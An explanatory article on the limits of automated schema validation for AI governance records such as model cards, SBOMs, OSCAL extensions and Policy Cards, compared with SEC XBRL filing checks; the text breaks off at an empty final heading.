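# What automated validation of AI governance records can and cannot establish

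## What does schema validation check?

An AI governance record is a document or data file that describes an AI system for the people who oversee, buy or use it. It may list the system's training data, its software components, or its score on a safety test. Developers and deployers increasingly write these records in structured formats, with named fields instead of free prose, so that software can check them in bulk. The basic automatic check is schema validation. A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields a record must have and the form their values may take. A program called a validator compares the record with the schema and accepts or rejects it.

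Validation catches many ordinary mistakes, such as a missing field or a number typed as text. But it doesn't examine the AI system itself, so a record can pass even if what it says about the system is false. A small example in JSON, a common text format for structured data, shows how.

### An invented evaluation record

Suppose a developer commissions a test of a language model and publishes the result as follows. The model, test and evaluator are invented.

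```json
{
  "model": "Heron-2",
  "test": "harmful-requests-v1",
  "refusal_rate": 0.71,
  "date": "2026-09-14",
  "evaluator": "Example Evaluators",
  "evidence": "file:/runs/0412/transcripts.json"
}
```

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declined, here 71 percent. The last field links to the transcripts of the test. A buyer who receives many such records might check them against this schema:

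```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["model", "test", "refusal_rate",
               "date", "evaluator", "evidence"],
  "properties": {
    "model":        { "type": "string" },
    "test":         { "enum": ["harmful-requests-v1",
                               "harmful-requests-v2"] },
    "refusal_rate": { "type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 1 },
    "date":         { "type": "string", "format": "date" },
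    "evaluator":    { "type": "string", "minLength": 1 },
    "evidence":     { "type": "string", "format": "uri" }
  }
}
```

The software first checks that the file is valid JSON. If a comma or closing brace is missing, it cannot read the file and stops. It then applies the schema's keywords, which *JSON Schema Validation* (Wright, Andrews and Hutton, 2022) defines. "Required" lists the names that must appear. "Type" sets the kind of value, so if the schema requires a number, 0.71 passes but "0.71" fails because the quotation marks make it text. "Enum" permits only the listed values, so a record that names an unlisted test fails. "Minimum" and "maximum" set a range. If the range is 0 to 1, a record fails when a developer enters 71 to mean 71 percent.

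Several of these rules check less than their names suggest. "Required" tests only that the field's name is present, so an evaluator entered as "to be confirmed" satisfies it. Wright and colleagues instruct the makers of validators to leave "format" unenforced unless the user turns enforcement on, so "last autumn" can pass as a date. Even with enforcement on, a validator checks only a link's syntax and is not expected to "attempt to connect to a URL". The evidence field can therefore hold a well-formed address for a file that does not exist.

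Suppose the evaluator measured 0.71, and someone changes it to 0.98 before publication. The validator accepts the false record just as it accepted the true one, because the new figure is still a number between 0 and 1, the six names are present, and the test is on the list. Lowering the permitted maximum to 0.95 would exclude this false record, but it would also exclude every true record of a model that refuses 98 percent of the requests.

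### Why a record cannot show its own truth

A more careful schema would not fix this. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines a schema as the description of a set of JSON values and a validator as a process that tests whether an input belongs to that set. Both versions of the Heron-2 record belong to the set. The draft forbids validation keywords from accepting or rejecting an input because of "third factors", meaning anything besides the schema and the input. A separate "outside verification" scheme may query other data sources, but the draft does not cover such schemes.

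Because schema validation needs no access to other files or services, it runs quickly and gives the same result for the same inputs on every machine. For the same reason, it does not test the AI system that the record describes.

The same limit applies to any test that reads only the record. If the developer retrains Heron-2 to refuse more often but keeps the name, its refusal rate for harmful requests might rise from 71 to 98 percent. A record that gives the rate as 0.98 would then be true of the retrained build and false of the original. The test's verdict depends only on the rules and the record, so it would be the same for both builds and wrong for one of them. Better rules don't solve this, because the test still doesn't examine the system.

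A reader can tell that some records are false from their contents alone. For example, no system can have a refusal rate of 1.4, because a proportion can't exceed 1. But the contents alone can't reveal a false value that is possible, such as one that a competent forger invented or an honest employee copied from the wrong row of a spreadsheet.

A test can draw on general knowledge from outside the record. A reviewer who knows that similar models refuse about 70 percent of these requests would look twice at a refusal rate of 0.98. That knowledge makes the figure surprising but doesn't show that it is false, because an accurate record of the retrained build would look just as suspicious.

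### Format rules, consistency rules and outside comparisons

The checks in the schema above are format rules, which test whether individual fields are present and correctly formed. Consistency rules compare entries in the record with one another. A third kind of check compares the record with something outside it.

A consistency rule can check almost nothing in the six-field record, because no entry constrains any other. Suppose the developer adds two counts, 1,000 requests and 710 refusals. A rule can now divide refusals by requests and compare the result with the stated rate of 0.71. If someone changes the rate to 0.98 but forgets the counts, the rule will detect the mismatch, but it won't if they also change 710 to 980.

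The record can be compared with outside evidence by counting the refusals in the transcripts or running the test on the model again. The transcripts contain 710 refusals, so the comparison would show that the recorded rate is false, whether or not the record is internally consistent.

| Entries in the record (true values: rate 0.71, 710 refusals in 1,000) | Format rules | Consistency rule | Count of the transcripts |
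|---|---|---|---|
| Rate 0.71, 710 refusals | accept | accepts | agrees |
| Rate 71, 710 refusals | reject | rejects | disagrees |
| Rate 0.98, 710 refusals | accept | rejects | disagrees |
| Rate 0.98, 980 refusals | accept | accepts | disagrees |

The last column assumes that the transcripts are genuine and come from the right model. If the person who changed the rate also altered the transcripts to match, comparing them would not reveal the change, so the usefulness of an outside check depends on who controls the source.

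Consistency rules usually need software beyond JSON Schema. Most of its keywords work "without I/O or querying data elsewhere in the same JSON instance", as Dusseault and colleagues put it. A schema can require one field to accompany another, but it can't divide one field by another. Sharma and Kunkel (2026), in *Ontological Knowledge Blocks*, built software that can, for an AI-assisted scheduler that allocates computing time among research groups. One of their rules computes |*a* − *b*| / max(*a*, *b*), where *a* and *b* are the hours recorded for two groups, and reports a violation if the result exceeds a fairness threshold. For 60 and 100 hours, the disparity is 0.4, which exceeds a threshold of 0.2.

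All three numbers in that calculation come from the record. A scheduler that gave out 60 and 100 hours but logged 90 and 100 would pass, and so would one whose record set the threshold at 0.5. Sharma and Kunkel object that ordinary compliance documents record claims without verifying evidence. In their design, the service itself emits a structured record with every decision. This removes a good deal of human error, since nobody has to remember or paraphrase what happened, but the rule still has no second source for the hours.

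How many errors a consistency rule catches depends on how much information is repeated in the data. *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (Jung, Restat and colleagues, 2026) measures this in an experiment, though on ordinary tables and not on governance records. The researchers divided a 1,000-row benchmark table of hospital data into five parts, had their software learn its rules from four clean parts, and introduced errors into the fifth. In one version, they replaced half the values in the affected text columns with other values from the same column, so every replacement was a legitimate value in the wrong place, much like 0.98 in place of 0.71.

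After values in the data were swapped, the score for accuracy of form fell by only 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. That metric compares each value with a list of values seen in the clean data, and the swapped values were already on the list. The metrics that count missing entries did not change. A consistency metric, which uses learned rules about when the value in one column determines the value in another, fell by 0.887.

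Consistency rules did very well on this table, but the swaps were random, and nobody was trying to keep the rows coherent. The method also needs columns that depend on one another. When Jung and colleagues applied it to a second table, of 745,380 synthetic patient records, it found no exact dependencies and returned no score. A short evaluation record with six unrelated fields is more like the second table.

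Range checks also missed a simulated unit error. When the experimenters divided values by 100, the results stayed inside the permitted interval and the range score did not change. The Heron-2 schema would likewise accept a refusal rate of 0.0071.

The experiment included one metric aimed at meaning. A large language model received sample records from the clean data and judged each value in the context of its row. Its score fell by 0.567 under the swaps. The model found many false entries, but since at most half the values were false, a fall of more than 0.5 implies that it also marked down some unchanged values.

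### Conformance, consistency, completeness and accuracy

The international standard ISO/IEC 25012 has separate names for the properties that these checks test. It sets out fifteen characteristics of data quality (ISO, 2008), and ISO confirmed it as current in 2025. *Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice* (Papastergios, Ehrlinger and Gounaris, 2025) quotes the relevant definitions.

Compliance is the degree to which data "adhere to standards, conventions or regulations in force". In AI governance the word usually means that a company or system obeys the law, so "conformance" is a safer term for a record's agreement with the rules of its format or standard. Consistency is the degree to which data are "free from contradiction" and coherent with other data. It applies both within a record and between records. For example, two reports of the same test that give 0.71 and 0.98 are inconsistent,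 even if each is coherent on its own. Completeness is the degree to which data have "values for all expected attributes and related entity instances". In practice it is often the share of expected fields that are filled in.

Accuracy is the degree to which data "correctly represent the true value of the intended attribute". This is the only one of the four definitions that refers to a true value, and that value is a property of the thing the data describe.

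The standard divides accuracy into two kinds. According to the entry *Accuracy* on a web portal for the ISO 25000 series, syntactic accuracy is closeness to a set of values that count as correct in form, and semantic accuracy is closeness to a set of values that count as correct in meaning. The false 0.98 has perfect syntactic accuracy, but a safety regulator or a buyer wants to know whether it is semantically accurate.

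Data-quality software blurs the distinction between valid form and accuracy. Papastergios and colleagues examined seven open-source tools, found 25 kinds of check, and linked 20 of them directly or indirectly to accuracy. Those 20 include tests of data type and text length, so a tool's "accuracy" score may rest on form alone. The survey also includes a check that compares a table with a second one that can serve as the source of truth, but only three of the seven tools have it built in.

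Jung and colleagues sorted the metrics in two companion standards by what a program needs to compute them. Most of these metrics divide the number of items that meet a requirement by the number to which it applies. A program can compute six of the nine completeness metrics from the data alone, because it only has to count entries. All four accuracy metrics also need clean reference data or a parameter from an expert, and the metric for semantic accuracy specifically needs the reference data.

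A record can have all of the other three properties and still be inaccurate. The version of the Heron-2 record with a rate of 0.98 and 980 refusals is false, even though it obeys every rule of the schema, contains no contradiction, and has an entry in every field.

Conformance, consistency and completeness do not establish accuracy, each for a different reason. Conformance depends on the choice of rules, which can change while the record and the system stay the same. In one of Sharma and Kunkel's test cases, the same record about a scheduler passed under their rule sets for the United States and China but failed under the one for the European Union, which required an explanation that the record lacked. Consistency requires only that statements agree with each other, so a false statement repeated in two places passes. Completeness counts entries regardless of their content. Papastergios and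 colleagues point out that "January 1st, 1970" often stands in for a missing date, and software that does not recognise the placeholder will count the field as filled.

An accurate record can still be incorrectly formatted or incomplete. For example, it may give the correct rate but enter it as "71 percent", which breaks the schema, or it may omit the evaluator. A failed format check is therefore weak evidence that a record is false. A contradiction is much stronger evidence, because when two entries about the same test run conflict, at least one must be wrong, although the validation rule cannot identify which.

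Checking conformance first still makes practical sense. In *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the ISO definitions to inventories of software components. They treat the properties as layers, with conformance at the bottom because software cannot reliably process a record that departs from its format. To compare the Heron-2 refusal rate with the transcripts, for example, a program must first find the rate and read it as a number.

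## Which AI governance records are checked by machine?

Software routinely checks two kinds of AI governance record today: the metadata that developers attach to published models, and inventories of software components, which can now include AI models. The European Union will require much fuller documentation for high-risk systems, but the law sets no machine-readable format for it. Most designs for letting software check claims about fairness, safety or legal compliance are research prototypes from 2025 and 2026.

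In all of these formats, a value is typed by a person, copied from another document, or computed by the software that builds and tests the system. The developer of the invented Heron-2 model might type the evaluator's name, copy the refusal rate from the evaluator's report, or have the test software write the rate directly. Computing a value avoids typing errors, but a program can still run a correct calculation on the wrong data. A schema validator checks only the finished value, so its result doesn't depend on how the value was entered.

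### Formats in everyday use

A model card is a document that describes an AI model's intended use, training, evaluation and limits. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, stores the card as a text file that starts with a block of structured metadata. The block's fields include the licence, language, training datasets and evaluation results. Hugging Face's servers check the block on upload and reject errors such as a licence code that is not on the site's list. A card with no metadata gets only a warning. The servers don't check the prose below the block, where developers usually describe risks and limits.

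Values reach model cards by all three routes. Hugging Face's training library can draft a card that includes the training run's settings and scores, so those values are computed at first. The developer can then edit the draft, and the format check can't distinguish an edited score from a computed one.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. The two main standards are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP. CycloneDX added support for machine-learning models and a structured model card in version 1.5 (2023). SPDX added separate sets of fields for AI models and datasets in version 3.0 (2024). An SPDX record can include details of a model's training, limitations and energy use, along with a safety risk rating of serious, high, medium or low.

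A program can generate much of an ordinary SBOM by reading the list of installed packages. No such list exists for a model's limitations or risk level, so a person usually has to supply them, and a validator will accept "low" for any model. CycloneDX also stores performance metric values as text, so its schema can't apply even the range check that caught a refusal rate of 71 in the Heron-2 example.

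### Technical documentation under the EU AI Act

The most demanding record is the technical documentation that Article 11 of the EU AI Act will soon require. The provider of a high-risk system must write it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, restates this duty. The documentation must cover at least the elements in Annex IV and give authorities the necessary information "in a clear and comprehensive form". Annex IV lists topics, such as the system's purpose, development, performance and risk management. Neither the annex nor the amended article prescribes a schema or a file format.

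Smaller companies may provide a simplified version of the same elements on a form that the European Commission has to create. Notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess some high-risk systems, must accept the form. It will standardise the layout for companies that use it, but the article doesn't require it to be machine-readable.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the timetable in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules take effect on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Several of the prototypes below predate the postponement and cite the earlier date of August 2026.

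Under the EU AI Act, a company will be presumed to comply with a requirement if it follows the matching "harmonised standard", a technical standard that the EU has officially recognised. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. So for most requirements, a program that reports compliance with the Act applies its developers' interpretation of the law.

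### An extension of OSCAL

*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) extends a computer security format to AI. The format is the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), developed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Organisations use it to record a system's security controls, meaning the requirements that an assessor can test, and the results of testing them. The researchers chose OSCAL partly because it already has validation software and has been adopted by FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies.

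The AI extension is still a prototype. Cilla Ugarte founded Venturalítica, the company that develops and maintains the software in the paper. The paper declares this interest, and the three co-authors declare no interests.

The extension adds 16 properties to the description of a control. The examples below come from a policy for a credit-scoring model.

| Purpose | Added properties | Examples |
|---|---|---|
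| What to measure, and how serious a failure is | metric_key, operator, threshold, target_type, severity | disparate_impact, >=, 0.8 |
| When to measure and how to respond | lifecycle_phase, evaluation_method, evaluation_window, enforcement_mode | training, block |
| Links to the company's risk documents | risk_id, treatment_id, policy_id, objective_id | R-042, T-017 |
| Why the threshold is defensible | threshold_justification, risk_acceptance_criteria, stakeholder_consultation_ref | EEOC Four-Fifths Rule (1978) |

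Disparate impact is the ratio between two groups' rates of favourable outcomes. Under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's Four-Fifths Rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination.

A run of the system goes as follows:

1. A compliance officer writes a policy file with the controls and their thresholds.
2. The developer adds two commands to the training script. One starts seven monitoring programs, and the other passes the data and the policy file to the checking software.
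3. The monitors record the hardware, the functions that the script calls and a CycloneDX list of installed packages, among other things. They also compute hashes of the data and the trained model. A hash is a short code that changes if the file changes.
4. For each control, the checking software selects a function from a library of 104, computes the metric and compares it with the threshold.
5. The software writes the outcomes to an OSCAL results file. A failed control adds an entry to a list of problems to fix and, if the policy specifies "block", stops the run.
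6. A validator compares the results file with NIST's official JSON schema.

People supply the 16 properties by typing them or copying identifiers from a risk register. The pipeline computes the metrics, hashes and package list. The validator runs last and takes only the finished file as input.

For the first test, the researchers trained a simple credit-scoring model on a public German dataset of 1,000 people. Before training, the data passed the control on gender, with a disparate impact of 0.818 against a threshold of 0.80, but failed the one on age, with 0.286 against 0.50. The researchers then reweighted the data to reduce the gender gap. The trained model's accuracy of 0.795 and the difference of 0.012 between the rates for men and women were both within the limits. The age problem remained because the reweighting addressed only gender.

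The files from this run fit NIST's schema even though a control had failed, because a correctly recorded failure is still valid under the schema. Validation here means that other OSCAL software can read the results, but it doesn't evaluate the model.

The paper contains a discrepancy that schema validation would miss. Its results table gives a gender ratio of 0.818, which passes, but its breakdown by group gives rates of 35.16 percent for women and 27.68 percent for men, a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and the two figures may describe different subsets of the data. A consistency rule that calculated the ratio from the group rates and compared it with the reported 0.818 would flag the mismatch.

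NIST's schema offers even less protection for the 16 new properties, because it doesn't define them. They are generic name-value pairs, and software ignores any name it doesn't recognise. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues present this as an advantage, since existing tools keep working, but it also means the official schema can't test whether a threshold is sensible. If the compliance officer had set the age threshold at 0.25 instead of 0.50, the control would have passed and the results file would still have been valid. The property for justifying a threshold is meant to let a human reader see such choices. The paper prints a justification for the gender threshold but none for the looser one on age.

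The second test system was a published model that marks 105 anatomical structures in CT scans. The researchers downloaded it instead of training it, as a hospital might. The software measured the model's accuracy separately by age and gender and produced 37 result rows, but the paper doesn't report their values. For a downloaded model, the hash identifies which file the hospital used but not how the publisher trained the model.

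Cilla Ugarte and colleagues describe the resulting bundle of files as "independently verifiable by an auditor", but the auditor would also need the data and the model to recompute a metric. The developer chooses which data to pass to the checking software, and neither test included a deliberately false input. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only tabular data and medical images, and leave language models to future work. They add that regulators would have to recognise the format before relying on it in assessments.

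### Policy Cards

The OSCAL files record what happened in a particular run. In *Policy Cards*, Mavračić (2025) instead proposes a record that sets rules for an AI agent, a system that takes actions such as making payments. Someone must check whether the agent follows these rules, since the rules themselves, unlike a reported refusal rate, aren't true or false.

A Policy Card is a JSON file with ten required sections: card metadata, deployment scope, applicable laws and policies, controls, obligations, monitoring, performance thresholds, change management, links to governance standards, and references. The core section is the controls, each of which specifies whether, under a given condition, an agent may take an action, may not take it, or must first escalate to a human.

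In Mavračić's banking example, the agent may pay up to 2,000 to a known payee if the customer has passed identity checks and the risk score is below 0.70. A higher risk score requires escalation, and a match on a sanctions list blocks the payment. A second card, for a medical triage assistant, forbids the agent from issuing a diagnosis and requires escalation when its confidence falls below 0.8.

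The validator first applies a JSON schema, which rejects cards with missing sections or unknown fields. It then checks that entries are consistent with each other. For example, a card can't expire before it takes effect, and the operator must keep logs for at least as long as the interval between reviews. The banking card meets the second rule because it sets log retention at 90 days and schedules a review every 14 days. Another rule checks that the evidence a control requires is also on the list of data to log.

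These validation rules would catch real drafting mistakes, but they don't test whether the controls make sense together. For example, a payment of 3,000 to a known payee, with every risk indicator clear, is too large for the rule that allows payments but doesn't trigger the published rules for escalation or refusal. The paper prints only some of the card's rules, so another rule may cover this case, but none of the validation rules Mavračić lists would detect such a gap. The schema also treats each condition as plain text, so a risk limit of 7.0 typed in place of 0.70 would pass.

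In the card's section on governance standards, the validator requires at least one code for each of three frameworks: NIST's AI risk framework, the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act. For instance, "EUAA-AnnexIV-3" refers to the third item of Annex IV. A person types these codes or copies them from a table of correspondences. A code shows that the card's author made a connection to the law, but the legal requirement may still be unmet.

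Before deployment, the validator checks only the card. Once the agent is running, a separate program is supposed to enforce the rules and log each decision, and auditors can replay the logs against the card. This second check concerns the agent's behaviour, but it depends on logs that the operator's own system produces, so an action that bypassed the logging would be missing from the audit.

Mavračić claims that the cards give regulators "concrete, machine-verifiable evidence that declared principles are enforced in real deployments". The published evidence is much weaker. It consists of example cards that pass the validator, including a third card for military mission planning. The paper reports no measurements of how often an agent obeyed a card. Mavračić is the sole author and works at Symbiotic Dynamics Ltd, which hosts the schema and software for free use. The paper has no statement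 of competing interests. According to a disclaimer, the materials are for research and education only, with no guarantee of fitness for "safety-critical or operational use".

### Compliance pipelines and a proposed risk label

Some newer prototypes test parts of the AI system as well as its documents. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) translates the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements into 43 pass-or-fail checks. The checks run before deployment, at deployment and during use, and each result goes into a record with the relevant article number.

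The checks use values from all three origins. One check covers the summary of training data that the Act requires from the supplier of a general-purpose model. A company that builds on the model receives this summary from the supplier. The check tests only whether the summary is present and machine-readable, so a false summary would pass. Paul and Nandy defend this on the legal grounds that the company doesn't control the supplier's training data and usually doesn't owe documentation for it.

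Another check does test the system. The pipeline attacks it with adversarial prompts and computes the share that it withstands, which must reach a threshold *T*:

*T* = max(*F*, *B* − *d*)

Here *F* is a minimum for the field, *B* is the robustness the provider claimed in its technical documentation, and *d* is the drop the company declares tolerable. Suppose *F* is 0.80 and *d* is 0.05. If the provider claimed 0.95, the threshold is 0.90, and a system that withstands 82 percent of attacks fails. If the provider had claimed only 0.85, the threshold would be 0.80 and the same system would pass. The pipeline computes the measured rate, but people supply the numbers that set the threshold. Paul and Nandy address this by recording all of these inputs with their sources, so that an assessor can dispute them.

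Paul and Nandy compared the pipeline with manual audits of two deployed systems, an advisory chatbot and a generator of marketing text. The pipeline reproduced all eight of the auditors' findings on the chatbot and all four on the generator. It cut the work on the chatbot from 72 hours to 18, including 14 that people spent reviewing the failures it flagged. This is better evidence than a demonstration that files are valid, but it comes from only two systems, and the comparison can't reveal problems that both the pipeline and the auditors missed. Paul and Nandy warn of "misplaced confidence", since a pass "certifies only the criteria encoded".

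In Ontological Knowledge Blocks, the design behind the scheduler example above, people write each obligation as a structured entry, and a compiler turns the entries into executable rules. The rules run only on evidence that the AI service itself produces.

Sharma and Kunkel ran 24 validations on a few cases they had written by hand, and every verdict matched their expectations. They admit that the cases may not cover all kinds of failure, and that a rule could fail to test what it should without any warning. Each rule names the type of object it tests. If the service labels its objects differently, the rule has nothing to test and reports no violation, so the record passes unchecked.

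The AI Risk Manifest is at an earlier stage. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) argues for an international "nutrition label" for AI systems, a JSON file with standard fields for bias, energy use, data sources and legal risk category. The paper includes sample files but reports no test of a working system. In the samples, the developer reports the fairness and accuracy scores, whether by typing them in or exporting them from an evaluation. Software could check that each score is present and compare it with a stated threshold.

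The developer would also sign the file cryptographically. Wasi and colleagues explain that a signature can show integrity, meaning that nobody altered the values after signing, but not truthfulness, meaning that the developer ran a fair evaluation on representative data. They warn that without outside verification, the manifests could become "compliance theater". They propose that independent auditors rerun the evaluations on the same data, using hashes in the manifest to confirm that the files match. This could reveal a misreported score, but the auditors would still have to judge whether the test set was representative.

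## How often are accepted XBRL filings wrong?

Financial regulators have relied on machine-checked records for much longer than AI regulators have, so their experience shows how often records pass their checks and are still wrong. In 2009 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted rules that require companies to report their financial statements in XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), which attaches a machine-readable tag to each figure. Companies file through the SEC's EDGAR system, which tests the tagged data before accepting it.

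Accepted filings often contain errors. In about 2020, according to XBRL International's *Why Tagging Errors mean Trouble*, an industry committee's automated rules found at least one error in 34 percent of the most recent filings. Many of those errors were minor. Nobody knows the full share of filings with errors, because the rules detect only certain kinds of mistake.

The errors in this section are tagging errors, such as a tagged amount that differs from the amount in the report that people read. A report can be false without any tagging errors. If a company invents its revenue and tags the invented figure correctly, the two versions agree.

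### How a company tags a figure

The SEC's *EDGAR XBRL Guide* (2024) gives the example of a company reporting its public float, the total market value of the shares held by outside investors rather than insiders such as directors. The company attaches a standard tag, called a concept, to the number and specifies its date, currency and precision. Standard concepts come from a shared dictionary, or taxonomy, which also records how they are related, such as which items add up to a total. A company can define its own concept if no standard one fits.

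Companies used to write a readable report and then tag a separate copy of the data. Under a newer format, Inline XBRL, the tags sit inside the readable report. The SEC phased it in for financial statements between 2019 and 2021, according to its *Semi-Annual Report to Congress Regarding Public and Internal Use of Machine-Readable Data* (2026). In simplified form, a company might tag a public float of $78 million like this:

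```html
The public float was $<ix:nonFraction
  name="dei:EntityPublicFloat" contextRef="midyear"
  unitRef="USD" decimals="-6" scale="6">78</ix:nonFraction> million.
```

A person sees only the sentence "The public float was $78 million." Software multiplies the 78 by ten to the power of the scale, which is 6 here, to get 78,000,000. The "contextRef" entry points to a company and date that the file defines elsewhere.

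The tag encloses the visible digits, so nobody has to retype them, which removes one source of error. Someone still has to choose the concept, date, sign and scale. If the scale in this example were 0 instead of 6, software would read a public float of $78, but the sentence would look the same to a person.

### Three layers of checks

According to XBRL US, the industry body for XBRL in the United States, a company's accountants typically run three sets of checks before they file. The third set comes from the XBRL US Data Quality Committee (DQC), a group of securities analysts, filing agents and companies that began in 2015.

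| Layer | What it tests | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| XBRL specification | Whether the file follows the technical standard | A tag that breaks the standard's syntax |
| EDGAR's acceptance tests | The SEC's own rules on format, expected facts and consistency | Revenue from Bonaire for the same year is $10 million in one place and $11 million in another |
| DQC rules | Problems in the financial content | A negative value for an item that can't be negative |

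EDGAR also checks some parts of a filing against information from outside the filing. For instance, the company's name and identification number must match the SEC's records. These checks establish which company the filing is about. EDGAR has no second source for checking the public float.

The DQC rules examine the figures more closely, but many are still range or consistency checks. One rule flags any percentage entered as a value above 10, which XBRL software reads as 1,000 percent. It would catch 71 entered instead of 0.71, the same mistake as in the Heron-2 example, but would miss 7 entered instead of 0.07.

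The second and third layers now overlap. Since 2021 the SEC has accepted a taxonomy of DQC rules that the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the US accounting standard-setter, approves. By March 2025 the committee had published 160 rules, 60 of which were in that taxonomy, according to XBRL US's *Data Quality Committee Joint Meeting with SEC Staff* (2025). EDGAR warns the company if its filing breaks one of these 60 rules.

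### Errors, warnings and the 2026 change

EDGAR classifies failures as errors or warnings and suspends a submission for errors but not for warnings, according to the SEC's *Understand Messages Reported by EDGAR*. A suspended submission doesn't count as filed until the company corrects and resubmits it.

According to the SEC's *Staff Interpretations and FAQs Related to Interactive Data Disclosure* (2024), EDGAR suspends the whole submission if the main document of an annual report has an XBRL error. If the error is in a separate XBRL exhibit, EDGAR usually removes that file and accepts the rest, and the company must file an amendment with corrected data. After a warning, EDGAR keeps the data as they are, and SEC staff only "encourage" the company to fix the problem in later filings.

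The SEC therefore publishes data that its own software has flagged. Its XBRL guide describes warnings as signs that facts are "incomplete, inconsistent with each other, misleading, ambiguous, or unreliable". Companies can see the same messages in advance by submitting a test filing, so they could have known about many of the problems flagged in live filings.

Whether a problem is classed as an error or a warning doesn't always depend on how important the information is to investors. In an original annual report, omitting the auditor's identification number is an error, but omitting the public float is only a warning.

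To avoid suspension, a company must enter something, but it need not be informative. Some annual reports contain unaudited statements, so there is no auditor to name. XBRL US (2022) tells the companies filing them to enter "N/A" as the auditor's name and 9999 as the auditor's number, because EDGAR won't otherwise accept the report. A foreign company with no tax number can avoid a warning by entering 00-0000000.

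A rule can be wrong about a particular filing, which is one reason to warn the company instead of suspending the filing. Some items that are normally positive can legitimately be negative in certain breakdowns, and according to the 2022 guidance, EDGAR's check for negative values doesn't allow for all of these exceptions. The guidance advises companies to run the more detailed DQC rule and, if their figures pass, to file them unchanged despite EDGAR's warning. If EDGAR treated every such warning as an error, it would reject accurate filings. Campbell Pryde, a member of the committee, has recommended that a new DQC rule run for a year before the SEC adopts it, so that testing can expose such cases.

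Companies pay a fee when they register securities for sale and must file the fee calculation in structured form. Since March 16, 2026, EDGAR has generally suspended filings with incorrect or incomplete fee data, where it previously issued warnings. The SEC's *Adoption of Updated EDGAR Filer Manual* (2026) says that some warnings will remain.

The SEC had planned this since 2021 and gave companies time to adapt. All filers have had to submit structured fee data since July 31, 2025, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Remember to Double-Check Filing Fee Exhibits* (2026). The firm explains that structured data allow automatic validation and reduce the number of mistakes SEC staff must correct by hand. Fee data suit automatic rejection better than most disclosures do, because software can repeat much of the calculation.

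The change should keep more detectable fee errors out of accepted filings. It doesn't make the tests better at detecting errors, and it doesn't apply to the public float, where a serious mistake can still pass without a warning.

### A public float of $78

In July 2025, XBRL US (2025) passed on a reminder from SEC staff, who had reviewed the public floats in annual reports for fiscal year 2024. One company had reported $78 million in the readable document but tagged the amount as $78.

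EDGAR's published tests for the public float explain how this can happen. An annual report must include the figure, and it must be visible to readers and be a decimal number. The guide also says the float should be in US dollars and should not be negative. A value of $78 meets all these conditions. The tests include no minimum, and a company with no common shares is supposed to report $0.

The SEC had already reported this problem in *Scaling Errors in Public Float* (2019), describing a company whose public float was $800 million in the readable report and $8 billion in the tagged data. Neither reminder gives the number of filings with such errors.

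Three months after the second reminder, the DQC released a rule specifically for this mistake, which took effect on December 15, 2025. According to XBRL US's *Scaling Error in EntityPublicFloat* (2025), the rule flags a public float below $1,000 or above $250 million for a company that identifies itself as a small business. It allows floats of up to $700 million if revenue is below $100 million, because the SEC's definition of a smaller company does too. For other companies, the limits are $1 million and $10 trillion, but the upper limit drops to $2.5 billion if the company's revenue suggests that it is small.

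The table applies these limits to a company whose true public float is $78 million.

| Tagged value | Size of the error | Small-business limits | Standard limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $78 | A million times too small | Flagged | Flagged |
| $78,000 | A thousand times too small | Not flagged | Flagged |
| $62.4 million | 20 percent too small | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| $93.6 million | 20 percent too large | Not flagged | Not flagged |
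| $780 million | Ten times too large | Flagged | Not flagged |
| $78 billion | A thousand times too large | Flagged | Depends on revenue |

Whether a range rule catches a mistake depends heavily on the size of the mistake. If the true value is *x*, the mistake multiplies it by *k*, and the rule accepts values from *L* to *U*, then the rule catches the mistake only if *kx* is below *L* or above *U*. A float reported as a millionth of its true value falls below the $1,000 minimum if the true float is under $1 billion, which covers every company the small-business limits are meant for. A float reported 20 percent too low falls below the minimum only if the true float is under $1,250.

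Narrower limits would also reject true values, as with the Heron-2 refusal rate. Even a rule based on a company's float from the previous year could not reliably detect a 20 percent error, because share prices often move that much in a year. They very rarely move a thousandfold, so a thousandfold error stands out against earlier filings even when the reported value is within the fixed limits, as $78,000 is here.

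Tagging the wrong number can produce a 20 percent error, but a wrong scale setting can't, because it changes a value only by powers of ten. For example, a report might mention that the float was $62.4 million a year earlier, and someone might tag that figure as the current one. Anyone who compares the tag with the sentence around it will see the mistake, but the range rule wouldn't flag it.

Repeated information can help a check find errors, as it did with the request and refusal counts in the Heron-2 record. Companies report their shares outstanding on both the cover page and the balance sheet, and the SEC's *Sample Letter to Companies Regarding Their XBRL Disclosures* (2023) includes a comment for companies that tag the two with "materially different values". The two figures usually refer to different dates, so small differences are normal and a check has to allow them. The public float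 usually appears only on the cover page, so a check often has nothing in the same filing to compare it with.

SEC staff also found public floats tagged with the wrong date. Companies should measure the float on the last business day of their second fiscal quarter. Some gave that date in the readable report but tagged the figure with the end of the fiscal year. The 2024 guide describes an EDGAR test that checks for a public float dated on or after the end of the reporting period. If the software follows that wording exactly, which it may not, it would accept the wrong date and produce a warning for the right one.

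Part of the difficulty is that different people write and tag the report. In *SEC Staff*, a blog post for securities lawyers, Dunshee (2025) observes that disclosure lawyers may not be "on the front lines of the tagging process" and urges them to take an interest in it anyway.

### Published error rates

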